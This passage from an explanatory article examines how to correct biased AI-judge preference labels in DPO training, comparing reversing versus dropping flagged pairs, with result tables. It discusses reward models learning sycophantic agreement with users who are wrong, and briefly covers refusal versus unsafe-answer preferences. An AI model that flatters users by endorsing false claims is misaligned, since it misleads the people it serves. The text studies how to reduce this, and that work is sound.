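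The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the human labels are independent of one another, and that some available policy matches the true reward. It also assumes that v is finite and that no relevant response is extremely unlikely under the starting model or in the human-labeled data. The last condition matters in practice because, if the small set contains no long answers, it can't reveal how the judge treats them. Xia and colleagues offer a second method that doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model but requires generating new responses throughout training.

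In the main experiments, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained policies, at a low sampling temperature (with little randomness), beat reference answers according to GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on all the true labels |
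|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction undid most of the harm from the false labels. But random reversals don't resemble length or agreement bias. If the longer response won 60% of the original pairs, reversing 40% of all labels at random would lower its share to 52%, so the simulated judge has less length bias than the original labels. A comparison with a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels would also show how much the AI labels contributed.

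A further experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as a real judge and a much larger Qwen model in place of people. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs. Ordinary DPO won 72.3% of comparisons, the corrected version 79.1%, and DPO on all of the larger model's labels 83.7%. The smaller judge's errors are presumably systematic, so this is a better test. But the larger model also judged the final responses, and if it is biased toward length or agreement, the experiment would count that bias as correct.

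### Reversing a label or dropping the pair

Reversing a pair's label changes the balance of wins twice as much as dropping the pair. If the longer response won 600 of 1,000 pairs, a developer can equalize the wins by dropping 200 of those 600 pairs or by reversing 100 of them, and reversing keeps all the data.

Relabeling also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. When the judge wrongly rejects a correct label, dropping the pair loses one good example, while reversing it adds a bad one. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with true and false claims, a judge that misjudges 8% of claims flags 147 of the 160 wins for false agreement, along with 38 wins for warranted agreement. The last row below gives the result if the same judge relabels every pair instead.

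| Treatment | Pairs left | Agreeing response wins, user right | Agreeing response wins, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 80% | 40% |
| Drop flagged pairs | about 815 | 79% | 5% |
| Reverse flagged pairs | 1,000 | 74% | 3% |
| Relabel every pair | 1,000 | 92% | 8% |

Dropping pairs and reversing their labels both nearly eliminate the wins for false agreement, but reversing does more damage to warranted agreement. This damage occurs because the judge checks only pairs in which the agreeing response won. If it checks every pair, it also repairs most of the 120 in which a response contradicted a user who was right. But the labels then depend entirely on the judge, and a misconception it shares with users would affect every pair on that subject.

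If the judge's probabilities are accurate, dropping labels never maximizes the number of correct ones. Suppose the judge gives each of 100 labels an 80% chance of being wrong. Reversing them gives about 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, while dropping them leaves no labels. At 50%, reversing gains nothing. Dropping is mainly a precaution against a judge whose probabilities can't be trusted, especially one that shares the bias in the labels.

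Reversing a pair's label can also teach the reward model a preference that it couldn't learn if the pair were dropped. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, dropping the pairs in which unsafe answers beat refusals would have weakened the model's bias against refusing, but raising its safety accuracy well above chance probably required pairs in which the refusal won. Movva and colleagues compared reversed labels only with unchanged ones, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain dropping the pairs would have achieved.

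When both responses are bad, reversing the label just rewards a different bad answer. For example, the longer response may be padded and the shorter one wrong, or both may endorse the same false claim. The developer can then drop the pair or write a better response. Dropping the pair is also the right choice when the judge answers "unknown" about a factual claim. Calling it a tie would be wrong, because one response may well be true and the other false.
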